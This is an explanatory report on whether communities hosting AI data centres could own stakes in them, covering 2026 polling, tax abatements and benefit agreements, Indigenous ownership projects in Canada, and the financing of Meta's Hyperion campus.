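# Community ownership stakes in AI infrastructure as a way of sharing its benefits

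## What would it mean for a community to own part of AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure is the land, buildings, electrical equipment and computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Its best-known part is the data centre, a large building full of servers that uses a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. The United States had more than 3,000 data centres operating in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), a summary of work by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Data centres used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and Kern, in *Should AI Data Center Neighbors Share in the Profits?*, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that the share will reach between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

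Community ownership would make some of the people affected by AI infrastructure part owners of it. They might hold shares in a data centre, in a power plant that feeds it, or in the power line that connects the two. Supporters expect this to give communities income from the AI boom and a say in what companies build and how they run it, perhaps even in how advanced AI is used. The *affected community* is everyone who bears the costs or effects of AI infrastructure, and people disagree about who that includes. The *host community*, which is easier to identify, is the town, county or Indigenous nation on whose land the infrastructure stands.

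### The layers and their owners

A data centre looks like one thing from the road, but several businesses usually share it. At the bottom are the land and the building. A property developer often assembles the site, puts up the building with its cooling and wiring, and rents it to a technology company. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, for example, the developer is a firm called NorthPoint, and the project has links to Amazon, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). (Heatmap is a news site that covers energy and climate.)

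The building needs electricity, which may come from a utility's power plants, an independent power company, or generators on the site. US President Donald Trump backed the last option in February 2026, saying that big technology companies must build their own power plants so that households do not face higher bills, as Reuters reported in *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). Transmission lines, which carry high-voltage power over long distances, are a separate layer. They typically belong to a utility whose profit rate is set by a public regulator.

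The building houses the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The industry calls both the chips and the capacity they provide *compute*. The chips may belong to a *hyperscaler*, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or to a smaller specialist that rents out computing, such as Crusoe or Nebius. An *AI developer*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds the models. It can do this without owning any of the layers beneath it, by paying for time on somebody else's chips.

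The division is not always clear, since a hyperscaler may own the land, the building and the chips together. It can also be very hard to see from outside. In *A Question of Fit*, a study from the California Institute of Technology, Kassir (2026) describes how non-disclosure agreements and opaque ownership structures keep basic facts about a project from residents until officials have made the main decisions. In *Introducing “The Data Centers Are Coming”*, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance calls for full public disclosure of every proposed facility and lists the owner and the end users as separate items, neither of which a resident may know.

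Shares in a transmission line give a community a claim on what the line earns, which is very different from what the chips or the models earn. They give no claim on the AI developer's profits and no vote at its meetings.

### What a stake is, and what it is not

An *equity stake* is a share of ownership in a business. In infrastructure, that business is often a *project company*, a separate company that exists to own one asset and carry its debts. The money left after the business has paid its running costs, taxes and lenders belongs to the owners, and the part they take out in cash is a *dividend*. Dividends can be large in a good year and zero in a bad one.

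A community can also be paid without owning a stake, through taxes, royalties or fixed payments. A government collects taxes by law, and its officials decide how to spend them. A royalty is a fixed percentage of revenue or output, which the company owes whether or not it makes a profit. For example, the lithium producer Albemarle pays 3.5% of its revenue from Chile's Atacama salt flats to 18 Indigenous communities and their council (Blair, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025, *Building Community Power*). A fixed payment is set in advance by contract. The developer of the South Fork offshore wind farm agreed to pay the town of East Hampton, New York, and its trustees $500,000 soon after signing, then $700,000 a year, rising by 2% annually for 25 years. The yearly payments add up to about $22 million, regardless of how the wind farm performs.

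Some arrangements fall in between. The Raglan nickel mine in northern Quebec pays Inuit communities 4.5% of its annual profit under a contract they signed in 1995. The payments rise and fall much as an owner's would, but such a contract does not by itself give the communities a shareholder's vote or a stake they could sell. *Free carried interest* gives a community real shares without requiring it to pay for them, which answers the objection that few towns have the money to buy into a data centre. A *community benefit agreement* is a binding contract in which a developer promises payments or conduct to a host community. It can include any of these forms of payment, along with promises about hiring, noise or water.

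A share ordinarily carries both a dividend and a vote, but a small stake can bring income with little influence. A community with 5% of a project company gets 5% of the dividends but is outvoted whenever the other owners disagree with it, and some shares carry no vote at all. People can also have a say over a project without owning any of it, for example through a *consent right*, which is the legal power to refuse a project or a decision. A county has something close to one when its zoning rules require the council to approve each data centre, though Kassir points out that many places allow data centres by right on industrial land, so the council may have little power to turn one down.

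### Why the question became urgent in 2026

American opinion turned against data centres quickly. Pew asked about their effects in January 2026 and again between 20 July and 9 August, when it surveyed 10,548 adults. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports the share of adults who called data centres "mostly bad" for each of five things:

| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise in points |
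|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Only 4% saw a mostly good effect in any of the first three. *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a 'dividend' for support* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area. It also reports that the share of Republicans and those who lean Republican who saw harm to nearby quality of life rose from 24% to 42%. Half of rural Americans, who live where developers plan most of the new projects, saw harm to the environment, up from 32%. In a separate survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July,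 up from 49% in the survey that ended in March. Majorities of both parties were opposed.

The Pew table suggests that money may not settle the matter. People complain least about the local economic effects, jobs and tax revenue. They object more to pollution, bills and living next door, and of those three only the bills concern money.

Opposition had by then become expensive for developers. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), published on 6 October, reports that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of data centre investment that year after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Roughly $1 trillion of investment faced serious opposition, and developers cancelled about half the projects that met a backlash in 2026. Heatmap built these figures from regulatory filings, local news and a running survey of public officials,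 and thinks they are too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending.

Other estimates are lower. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same months. Kern cites a tracker of 69 large projects that developers abandoned or officials refused since January 2024, which lists local opposition as a factor in only 33. Heatmap's total for projects that failed after local opposition therefore probably includes some that would have failed anyway. Still, even the lowest of these numbers gives a developer a strong reason to pay for goodwill.

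Trump drew that conclusion on 21 October, two weeks before the midterm elections. He wrote on Truth Social that companies wanting "to make their Data Centers popular" should pay the community, or individuals within it, a "dividend". He added that he had seen unpopular data centres become "extremely popular" once the parties struck a financial deal. As Almazora notes, he did not explain how large the dividend would be, who would fund it or how it would reach people. He also did not mention shares. A dividend ordinarily goes to owners, but Trump was describing a cash payment without ownership.

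The idea of a data centre dividend came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank. In an interview with Heatmap, *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026), the institute's head of research, Sam Lyman, compared it to the Alaska Permanent Fund, the state fund that sends Alaskans a cheque out of oil and mineral money. In Lyman's plan, the cheques would go to residents of rural counties and come from the property and other taxes that data centres pay, after the county had provided for schools, public safety and infrastructure. The money would be a budget surplus rather than a dedicated fund, so later commissioners could presumably spend it on something else. That same week, according to Reuters, Anthropic committed 5% of its stock to a fund for the "public good" and Elon Musk pledged a SpaceX share to every American child. Those offers involved actual shares, but neither depended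 on living near a data centre.

Heatmap polled 2,500 registered voters in early to mid October, asking what one-time payment they would accept for a data centre near their home. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people entered the maximum of $999,999. The poll predates Trump's post and asked about a single payment rather than a lasting share, which people might judge differently. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with his account of hated projects becoming popular once the money arrives. On 3 November, people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres, by Hatfield's count, and the title of AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reflects that opposition. Developers' actual offers, in cash and in contracts, vary a good deal from town to town.

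### Who asks for ownership, and why

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes the clearest call for real ownership. Its *Enable Partial Ownership or Carried Shares of Profit Provisions* advises local governments to certify frontline communities, meaning those most exposed to the harm, as part owners of data centre infrastructure where those communities ask for it. Because ownership brings risk as well as profit, AI Now wants protection for the new owners, for example through "free equity or no-interest loans". It also concedes that the scheme may work only where the people involved already have a well-established body that can receive and manage money.

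The AI Now Institute treats community ownership as a fallback. It wrote the toolkit that contains the ownership proposal mainly to help people stop, slow or restrict data centres, on the ground that they use up local resources, raise bills and return too little. It offers the rest of its advice, including ownership, for places where that fails. In *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements*, the institute writes that such agreements "pale in comparison to legislation".

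The proposal rests on the work of Blair and colleagues, who wrote for the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank. They studied agreements between companies and communities at mines, factories, wind farms and power lines, using interviews, published research and the contracts themselves. Their focus was energy, and they did not study data centres. They found that developers tend to seek an agreement late, to limit dissent and speed up the project. In renewable energy, communities often get a modest fee that passes through local or state government and may do little for the people most affected. Part ownership is one of five kinds of financial term they suggest communities bargain for. They also argue that binding agreements which treat communities as partners win more lasting local support. However, they favour such agreements, and they base this judgement on cases they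 selected, without comparing them with similar places that had no agreement.

Both groups give the example of the Morongo Band of Mission Indians, a Native American tribe near Palm Springs, California, which part-owns a transmission line with the utility Southern California Edison. The circumstances were unusual because the utility's right to run its line across tribal land was about to expire, the law restricted its power to take the land, and a detour would have cost about half a billion dollars. The tribe already had the right to withhold consent, and it used that right to get its stake. A town without that right, facing a developer that can build in the next county, should not expect the same terms.

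There is also a commercial case for ownership. Janine Yorio, who runs a company that organises households near data centres and negotiates benefits for them, told Kern that developers will have to enrich the neighbours directly, with lower bills, "an ownership stake or shares of stock in AI companies". Yorio argues that tax revenue goes to a whole municipality while the nearest houses bear the burden, and that angry neighbours are now the industry's biggest risk. Yorio would profit from such deals, and Kern notes that nobody has yet established how well the model works.

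None of these advocates says much about how a minority owner would influence decisions, although influence is a large part of what residents want. Much of the anger Kassir describes is about procedure. People learned of decisions after companies and officials had made them, and responded with moratoria, disclosure rules and demands for hearings. Kassir also sees a practical reason to listen to residents, because they know what burdens their town already carries and which trade-offs they would accept, and outside experts cannot easily work that out. A dividend would not address the complaint about procedure, but a vote might if it came early enough and covered the right decisions.

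Neighbours have barely begun to own AI infrastructure, so the evidence on whether it would work has to come from similar arrangements elsewhere. Indigenous nations in North America have bought into power lines and power plants. Some governments have required wind and solar developers to offer part of their projects to people living nearby. Oil and mining regions have long received a share of the revenue from what companies extract, and several states and countries have put resource money into *sovereign wealth funds*, state-owned funds that invest on the public's behalf.

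## What have communities hosting data centres been offered so far?

Host communities have so far received money from data centres, mostly as tax, but rarely an ownership stake. Developers also provide gifts, household credits and contractual payments, worth from about $50 to more than $3,000 per resident over the life of a deal. The few projects with real community owners are mostly Indigenous, and the large ones are still being planned.

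### Taxes, and the exemptions that give them back

Property tax in much of the United States covers a company's equipment as well as its building, and the AI chips in a data centre are worth far more than the building. Loudoun County, Virginia, has gained more from this than anywhere else. It has over 25 million square feet of data centres in operation and another 4 million under construction, according to *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments. County estimates for 2025 put the tax they pay at close to $900 million a year, or roughly $2,000 per resident. Loudoun collected this under ordinary tax law, and it is far more per year than any of the negotiated deals described below pays. Other counties are unlikely to repeat this, because the industry gathered in Loudoun for the unusually dense fibre network left behind by the internet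 company AOL, which arrived in 1997.

Counties without that advantage often compete by offering tax breaks. An abatement exempts some or all of a property's value from tax for a number of years, while a rebate returns tax already paid. Under a test from the Federation of American Scientists, a town that grants an abatement saving the developer $90 a year for ten years needs at least $900 in other payments to break even.

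Cedar Rapids, Iowa, has agreed to return about $29 in tax to a data centre developer for every dollar the developer puts into a community fund. The agreement returns 70% of the developer's property tax for 20 years, worth an estimated $529 million, and the developer contributes $18 million to the fund over the life of the project. The city may still be better off, as defenders of such deals usually argue, because it keeps several hundred million dollars it would not have received if the project had gone elsewhere. But the city cannot check whether a less generous offer would have lost the project, since only the developer knows what terms it would have accepted.

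El Paso, Texas, rebates 80% of a data centre developer's city property tax. City and county incentives for the first phase come to around $110 million if the developer keeps 50 jobs, or $2.2 million per job. The Federation of American Scientists advises governments to grant only exemptions that they can reopen after five years, because nobody knows how fast these properties will gain value. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, two-thirds of voters backed a rule that cost the town nothing and requires a public vote to approve any tax incentive for a data centre developer.

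State governments can also decide how much of the tax stays local. Under West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in April 2025, half of the property tax from large data centres goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax. The host county keeps 30%, and the other counties share 10% by population. The rest goes to two state funds, one for economic grants and one for the electricity grid. The law also stops counties and towns from applying their own zoning and noise rules to these projects, so the host county loses its power to refuse them.

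### Gifts and household credits

Some developers pay for things that residents can see. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) lists a $15 million animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, from Compass Datacenters, and $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, from Meta. In Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million towards a recreation centre in the city of Saline. The centre will get a waterfall and a lazy river. The data centre is in neighbouring Saline Township and costs $43 billion, so the gift is about 0.02% of the project's cost.

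Other developers offer cash directly to households. NorthPoint offered to pay every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 if it is allowed to build there. That matches the median price in Heatmap's poll, but some residents called it a bribe.

Digital Realty, which builds and rents out data centres, made the offer that drew most attention, in the small city of De Soto, Kansas. At the end of September 2026, the city's planning commission approved the company's project beside a Panasonic battery factory while residents were collecting signatures to ban data centres, according to *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto* (Ledonne, 2026). Two weeks later, the company offered every household $1,000 a year in utility and property tax credits for ten years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). Ledonne's local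 report, *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households*, gives the amount as "up to" $1,000 and describes neighbours as unsure about the offer.

The credits offered in De Soto total $20 million, according to The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026). Spread over ten years, that would pay for 2,000 full credits of $1,000 each year, equivalent to about $330 a year for each of the city's roughly 6,000 residents.

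Digital Realty would get back 80% of the new property tax its buildings generate, as reimbursement for eligible costs, because the site lies in a special taxing district. The remaining 20% would go to infrastructure and to cleaning up a former army ammunition plant. The city also expects $6 million a year in sales tax on the campus's electricity, three times the value of the credits, and would receive that money whether or not the company gave households anything.

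On 19 November the council postponed its vote because members wanted more time to review the 150-page development agreement and its tax incentives. By then the plan had shrunk from nine buildings to two, on 274 of the company's 1,435 acres. The $1,000 household credits are due to begin in 2027. Unless the council writes them into a binding agreement, a household that does not receive its credit will have little legal basis to sue.

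### What the contracts contain

A community benefit agreement is harder for a developer to abandon. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements between local governments and data centre developers, some of which it obtained only through public records requests. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefit agreement. The federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* explains that non-disclosure agreements are one reason such contracts are hard to find.

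The table lists the main payments and what the developer gets in return. The sums per resident are the total promised divided by the 2020 census population. The Warrenton figure uses Warren County's population because county services receive most of the money.

| Place | Promised to the community | Total per resident | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, Missouri | About $16 million for a city fund | $50 | No local tax break |
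| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | $130 | 70% tax rebate for 20 years |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for two funds | $350 | No tax break in the agreement |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for listed projects | $400 | Zoning rules frozen during construction |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly over 15 years | $2,200 | Most equipment tax waived for 15 to 20 years |
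| De Soto, Kansas (offer only) | $20 million in household credits over 10 years | $3,300 | 80% of new property tax, for project costs |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million, mostly over 10 years | $3,500 | Equipment tax cut by 75% to 100% for 25 years |

The largest sums per head come with the largest tax breaks, so a good part of the money is tax that the community would otherwise have collected. In Festus, the payments depend on the developer receiving its tax abatement, and they stop after the tenth year, while the abatement runs for another fifteen. Small populations also raise the sums per head, since a similar payment is divided among far fewer people in Festus than in St. Louis.

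Frederick County, Maryland, reached an agreement with a developer worth more than $110 million for school renovations, parks, a fire engine, farmland preservation and other projects. The county can move money between these projects without asking the developer. It also secured a noise limit of 55 decibels, where the zoning would have allowed 70. The agreement came after the Maryland Supreme Court blocked a vote that residents wanted in November 2026 on a 2,614-acre zone the county council had approved for data centres. The court ruled that voters cannot overturn zoning ordinances by referendum and that the question was unclear in any case.

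Residents had asked for a say but got a long list of public works. In return, the county gave up some of its own say by freezing its zoning rules for the period of construction. It is automatically in breach if it later passes any measure that reduces what the developer can build or restricts how the developer uses the land.

The other agreements also focus mainly on money. Eight of the ten include financial contributions, but only six mention water and five mention noise, and the environmental terms are often vague or optional. The agreements are therefore strongest on local economic effects, which Americans complain about least. The Festus agreement is a partial exception because it includes an offer to buy homes within 1,000 feet of the site.

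Some of these commitments are much easier to enforce than others. In Lancaster, a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not, backs the $20 million. Marysville, Ohio, can recover up to three years of waived tax if its data centre shuts down for more than a year. Pima County, Arizona, has much less protection. The dollar figures in its agreement are projections, the developer spends at its sole discretion, and the county cannot ask a court to order the developer to fulfil the agreement.

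St. Louis advertises a guarantee on both jobs and revenue. Its term sheet requires 25 jobs in the first year and 100 a year after that, and the developer owes $2,000 for each job it fails to provide, or at most $200,000 a year. The developer also owes $15,000 for every $100,000 by which annual taxes fall short of the forecast. The city's stronger remedy is to revoke the occupancy permit if the developer breaks the permit's conditions and does not fix the breach.

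No local government has yet had to test the clauses about closure. Several officials and experts told the Federation of American Scientists that they knew of no data centre that had shut down. Many of the contracts also let the developer transfer its obligations to an affiliate or a buyer without the town's consent, so a town may end up dealing with a company it never bargained with. An owner with shares in the project company would at least have been present when the sale was discussed.

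Promises of this kind also lapse if the project is cancelled. QTS, another large developer, withdrew its plan for a campus costing about $12 billion in DeForest, Wisconsin, in January 2026, after the village declined to go ahead with annexing the land.

### Public title without public ownership

Some cities and counties already own data centres, at least on paper. Warrenton, Missouri, will issue $85 billion in bonds under a state law known as Chapter 100 and take legal title to the computing equipment. The city had 8,429 residents in 2020, so the bonds amount to about $10 million per resident.

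The arrangement is a way to avoid property tax. Usually, the city issues bonds, which the company or one of its affiliates buys. The city uses that money to buy the equipment and leases it back to the company. The rent equals the payments due on the bonds, so it returns to the company as bondholder. Because a public body holds the title, the equipment is exempt from the tax until the bonds are paid off. The company then takes back the title for a token sum.

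The developer replaces the tax with a negotiated *payment in lieu of taxes*. In Warrenton, most local bodies receive 25% of the normal tax, but the ambulance and fire districts can claim the full amount. The land and buildings are still taxed.

New Mexico does this with industrial revenue bonds. In September 2025, Doña Ana County commissioners approved up to $165 billion of them for Project Jupiter, a campus meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers promised $360 million over 30 years in lieu of tax, or about $55 a year for each county resident. In Georgia the scheme is called *bonds for title*. A local development authority holds the property and leases it to the company. The county taxes only the value of the lease, which starts low and typically rises to the full amount over about ten years.

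De Soto also uses industrial revenue bonds for an earlier $3.1 billion campus, which the council approved in August 2025, according to the City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project* (2025). The Johnson County Post reported that the agreement also caps the fees the city can collect on the finished campus's electricity at $5.5 million a year, rising by 1.5% annually. If the campus uses more power than expected, the city's fee income will not rise in proportion.

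These governments own property worth billions but earn no profit from it, because the rent only repays the bonds. They also have no control over it, because they sign away a landlord's usual powers to raise the rent, refuse to renew the lease or sell to somebody else. Officials make the real decision when they choose whether to issue the bonds at all. The schemes do show that a small city can hold legal title to AI equipment when a company finds it useful. Whether a town may hold shares that carry risk and profit is a separate legal question.

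### The communities that own something

Ownership has gone furthest among Indigenous nations in Canada, many of which already hold stakes in power lines and power plants. *2026 Update on Trends in Indigenous Equity Investments in Canada* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, counts almost 200 energy and related projects with Indigenous owners. Two of the recently announced projects, which the bulletin does not name, are AI data centres, one in Alberta and one in British Columbia.

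The Alberta project is very probably Mihta Askiy, which the Woodland Cree First Nation announced in July 2025. According to the Western Standard, the plan is to take over a half-finished power plant near Peace River and run a data centre on 650 megawatts of gas generation, with 51% Indigenous ownership and first power by mid-2027. On 4 March 2026 the federal regulator decided that the project needs no further assessment (Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, *Mihta Askiy Data Center Project*, 2026).

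The First Nation's 51% stake does not by itself give it control of the project. The project belongs to a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business while the limited partners put in capital, share the profit and ordinarily stay out of management. The general partner is Cree Ative Datacenter Corp GP, which the Government of Alberta lists as a wholly owned subsidiary of the developer, Sovereign Digital Infrastructure. The First Nation may have negotiated the right to approve large decisions, as partners in its position sometimes do. Without that right, it could be entitled to most of the profit but have little power over how the plant and data centre operate.

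Lubicon Lake Band (2026), a neighbouring community, wrote to the federal regulator in January to object that the site lies within its own territory, where its members hunt, fish, trap and hold ceremonies. The Band would own none of the project, while another affected community would own a majority.

Fasken's British Columbia project could be either of two, neither of them close to operating. DMG Blockchain Solutions' *DMG Announces Partnership with Malahat Nation* (2024) describes a 30-megawatt plan by the Malahat Nation, on Vancouver Island, and the computing company DMG, with each developing half. The Malahat would also own most of a new utility supplying the site. The partners have signed memoranda of understanding, but the industry directory Baxtel listed the definitive agreement as still pending in June 2026. The Prince George Citizen reported that the Prophet River First Nation would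 be majority owner of a data centre near Fort St. John but had not yet determined its size or cost.

The Indigenous data centres already operating are small or do ordinary hosting. *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* (Chan, 2026) describes one that the Wiikwemkoong Unceded Territory in Ontario installed for its own records, including video of people speaking their Anishinaabe language. It gives the community control over its own information and was never meant to make money. In the United States, the Forest County Potawatomi opened a commercial data centre in Milwaukee in 2013, and the Navajo Nation's utility has data centres of its own. Both predate the AI boom. The Colusa Indian Community in California has a newer project, which is still at the planning stage.

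Some partnerships with First Nations don't include an ownership stake. Bell Canada is building a 300-megawatt AI data centre near Regina, Saskatchewan, beside land that the George Gordon First Nation acquired. Its agreement with the nation covers contracts and jobs, described as "Indigenous procurement participation and workforce development" in paNOW's *George Gordon First Nation excited for Bell Canada partnership* (2026). Six months later, a member of the nation was raising concerns about the project and some local people were complaining of a lack of consultation, according to Raine's *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns* (2026).

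### The communities that refused

Some communities have rejected data centres rather than seek a better offer. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, the first that an American city had passed by ballot. In Oklahoma, the Cherokee Nation has banned data centres on its land, and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's council voted against a proposal to put one on a tribal ranch. Opponents of that proposal did not want to lose farmland and water. Both nations could have bargained for a share as landowners.

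Quinn (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, reports that a small "green edge data centre" proposed in the Cree community of Waswanipi, in northern Quebec, has met passionate opposition on social media, although its supporters insist that critics have misunderstood its purpose and scale. The project met this opposition even though the Cree Nation Government had helped to fund the company behind it.

First Nations that do not own the site have to challenge projects from outside. The energy company behind a proposed gas plant and data centre near Wabasca, Alberta, has apologised to the Bigstone Cree Nation over the project (Khanna, 2026). Also in Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has gone to court over the water licence for Wonder Valley, a giant AI data centre that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build on its territory. O'Leary's company asked the judge to dismiss the case, but the judge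 refused, finding the company's connection to the licence "both contingent and speculative" (APTN News, 2026). The nation, which owns no shares in the project, still has to win the case itself.

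## Which part could a community own, and what would it earn?

Most people who ask for a stake in a data centre mean a share of the building, which can earn money. A free 5% share of a 300-megawatt campus would earn a town of 10,000 people about $480 per person per year at the interest rates of late 2025, but almost nothing at the rates riskier AI borrowers faced a year later. The other layers earn more or less depending on who the customer is and how long they have promised to stay.

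### Six things to own

| Layer | Who pays the owner | Usual contract | Working life | Debt share of cost | Return owners expect | How owners lose their money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The data centre's owner, in ground rent | 50 to 99 years | Unlimited | Little or none | 5% to 7% of land value | Lenders seize land that the owner pledged |
| Building and power connection | One tenant, in rent | 4 to 18 years | About 30 years | Nearly 90% | 10% to 12% | The tenant leaves before the owners repay the debt |
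| On-site power plant | The data centre, for electricity | 10 to 20 years | 25 to 40 years | 60% to 70% | 10% to 15% | The only customer leaves, or fuel costs jump |
| Transmission line | Everyone who uses the grid | No end date | 40 years or more | About half | About 10% | The regulator refuses to allow some costs |
| Chips | An AI developer or cloud customers | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 6 years | About 60% | More than 12% | Newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive |
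| Shares in an AI developer | Customers of its models | None | As long as the company lasts | Varies | Growth, with few dividends | A rival's models win |

The figures for buildings and chips come mainly from deals signed in 2025 and 2026. Those for land and power are rules of thumb from older kinds of infrastructure, and individual contracts can differ a lot.

Land is the safest part to own and earns the least. The 300-megawatt campus in the example below covers about 600 acres. Even at $50,000 an acre, many times the price of ordinary farmland, the site would be worth $30 million. A 6% ground rent would bring in $1.8 million a year, while the building's tenant will pay about $500 million. If the project fails, the landowner gets the site back, perhaps with a half-built shell on it. The main danger is a clause that pledges the land as security for the developer's loans, because the lenders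 could then take it.

A power plant that serves one data centre is riskier than an ordinary plant. If the data centre closes, the plant may have no customers unless a grid connection lets it sell its electricity to somebody else. Lenders are therefore careful with plants that lack a firm buyer. According to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of documents on a large data centre deal, they usually want owners to put up 30% to 40% of the cost and expect earnings of 1.4 to 1.5 times the debt payments.

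A transmission line depends much less on any one customer. A regulator sets charges that cover the line's costs and allow the owners a profit, the *regulated return*, on the money they put in. Suppose a line costs $200 million, half of it borrowed, and the regulator allows 10% on the rest. The owners earn $10 million a year at first, and less as the line ages and its book value falls. A 5% stake would cost $5 million and at first pay $500,000 a year, or $50 for each person in a town of 10,000.

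The line is a safe investment because households and businesses across the grid, including the community's own members, pay for it. They may keep paying if the data centre that needed the line goes away. Louisiana faces a similar question about power for Meta's Hyperion campus, as the title of *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026) shows. The state's Public Service Commission was due to consider a plan by the utility Entergy at its December 2026 meeting.

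Chips cost more than the rest of a data centre. An Oracle executive said that the $16 billion estimate for the company's Michigan campus left out chips and network equipment that could add $30 billion to $40 billion, according to *Mid-day Briefing* (2026), a news digest. Chips and network equipment would then make up about two-thirds of the total. In *Study*, the anonymous investment blogger findvalue23 estimates that each gigawatt of data centre needs $35 billion to $42 billion of chips. By that estimate, a 300-megawatt campus would need at least $10.5 billion of them.

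The blogger also describes a company that raises about $7.5 billion from owners and $12.5 billion from lenders to buy chips and rent them to Elon Musk's xAI for five years. The lenders get about 12.5% interest, so the owners, who are paid after the lenders, must expect more. With the same split between owners and lenders, a 5% ownership stake in the chips for a 300-megawatt campus would cost nearly $200 million, or $20,000 for each resident of the town. The owners would also have to buy new chips two or three times during a 15-year building lease.

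A share in an AI company is a claim on the business that uses this equipment, but it may pay little cash. Meta, which runs social networks and develops AI models, made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and paid $1.3 billion of it in dividends. Meta also has two classes of share that pay the same dividend but carry different voting rights, so an investor can receive the full dividend with much less voting power. Proposals for public stakes in AI developers mostly involve national funds rather than host communities.

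### How Meta and Blue Owl financed Hyperion

The building is harder to value than the other layers because its owners borrow nearly all the money. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-documented case. Meta began construction in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025, it moved the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80%, and Meta kept 20%. The venture pays about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment, but not for the chips.

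Beignet Investor, a company set up for the deal, sold $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, due in 2049. Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. The debt is 90% of the $30.4 billion total, according to slides from Columbia Business School, and Blue Owl paid $2.5 billion for its 80% stake.

Blue Owl's funds also put about $7 billion in cash into the venture, and about $3 billion of that went to Meta. MTS counts all $7 billion as owners' money and concludes that the owners supplied 22% of the financing. Columbia's figure of 10% is more plausible, because Meta said Blue Owl would borrow part of the capital it raised.

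The owners will earn nothing until the leases start in 2029. Meta has promised about $12.3 billion in rent over the first four years, or $3.1 billion a year, and can renew for up to 20 years in total. Since the bonds last much longer than the first leases, lenders wanted protection in case Meta left.

Meta gave them a *residual value guarantee*. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed sum, Meta pays the difference. The agreed sum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Lenders competed fiercely for the deal because of this guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, 2025).

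Meta may also have agreed to cover construction costs beyond 105% of the budget and to pay rent even if the buildings are late, according to the blogger findvalue23. MTS repeats a claim by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that Meta also guarantees Blue Owl a minimum return, a guarantee Meta did not mention in its announcement. Meta could lose at most about $46 billion, counting its stake, the rent, its remaining share of the building costs and the guarantee.

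Meta could have borrowed the money itself more cheaply. Columbia estimates the extra interest at $5.7 billion over the life of the bonds. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. The rating agencies disagree about whether investors should accept that. S&P doesn't count the guarantee as debt, because it thinks the campus is worth comfortably more than the guaranteed sum. Moody's warned in February 2026 that such guarantees can hide real obligations, and Meta's auditor, EY, flagged the deal as a "critical audit matter", according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), a report in the bond-market trade journal IFR.

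A 5% stake in the venture would earn Richland Parish about $16 million a year, or about $800 for each of its roughly 20,000 residents. MTS puts debt cover at about 1.12, which means $1.12 of rent for every dollar due to lenders. That would leave the owners about 11 cents of each dollar of rent, or some $330 million a year. At Columbia's figures, the stake would cost about $156 million, or $7,800 per resident, and return a little over 10% a year. The estimate is rough, partly because accounts of the deal differ on whether the bond debt falls on the whole venture or only on Blue Owl's share.

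The parish would have very little control. Meta will manage the property, but it says it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances, which are about finding new tenants and selling buildings. Blue Owl presumably makes those decisions. Meta's interests as a tenant also differ from those of an outside shareholder, who would lose out if Meta negotiated a lower rent at renewal.

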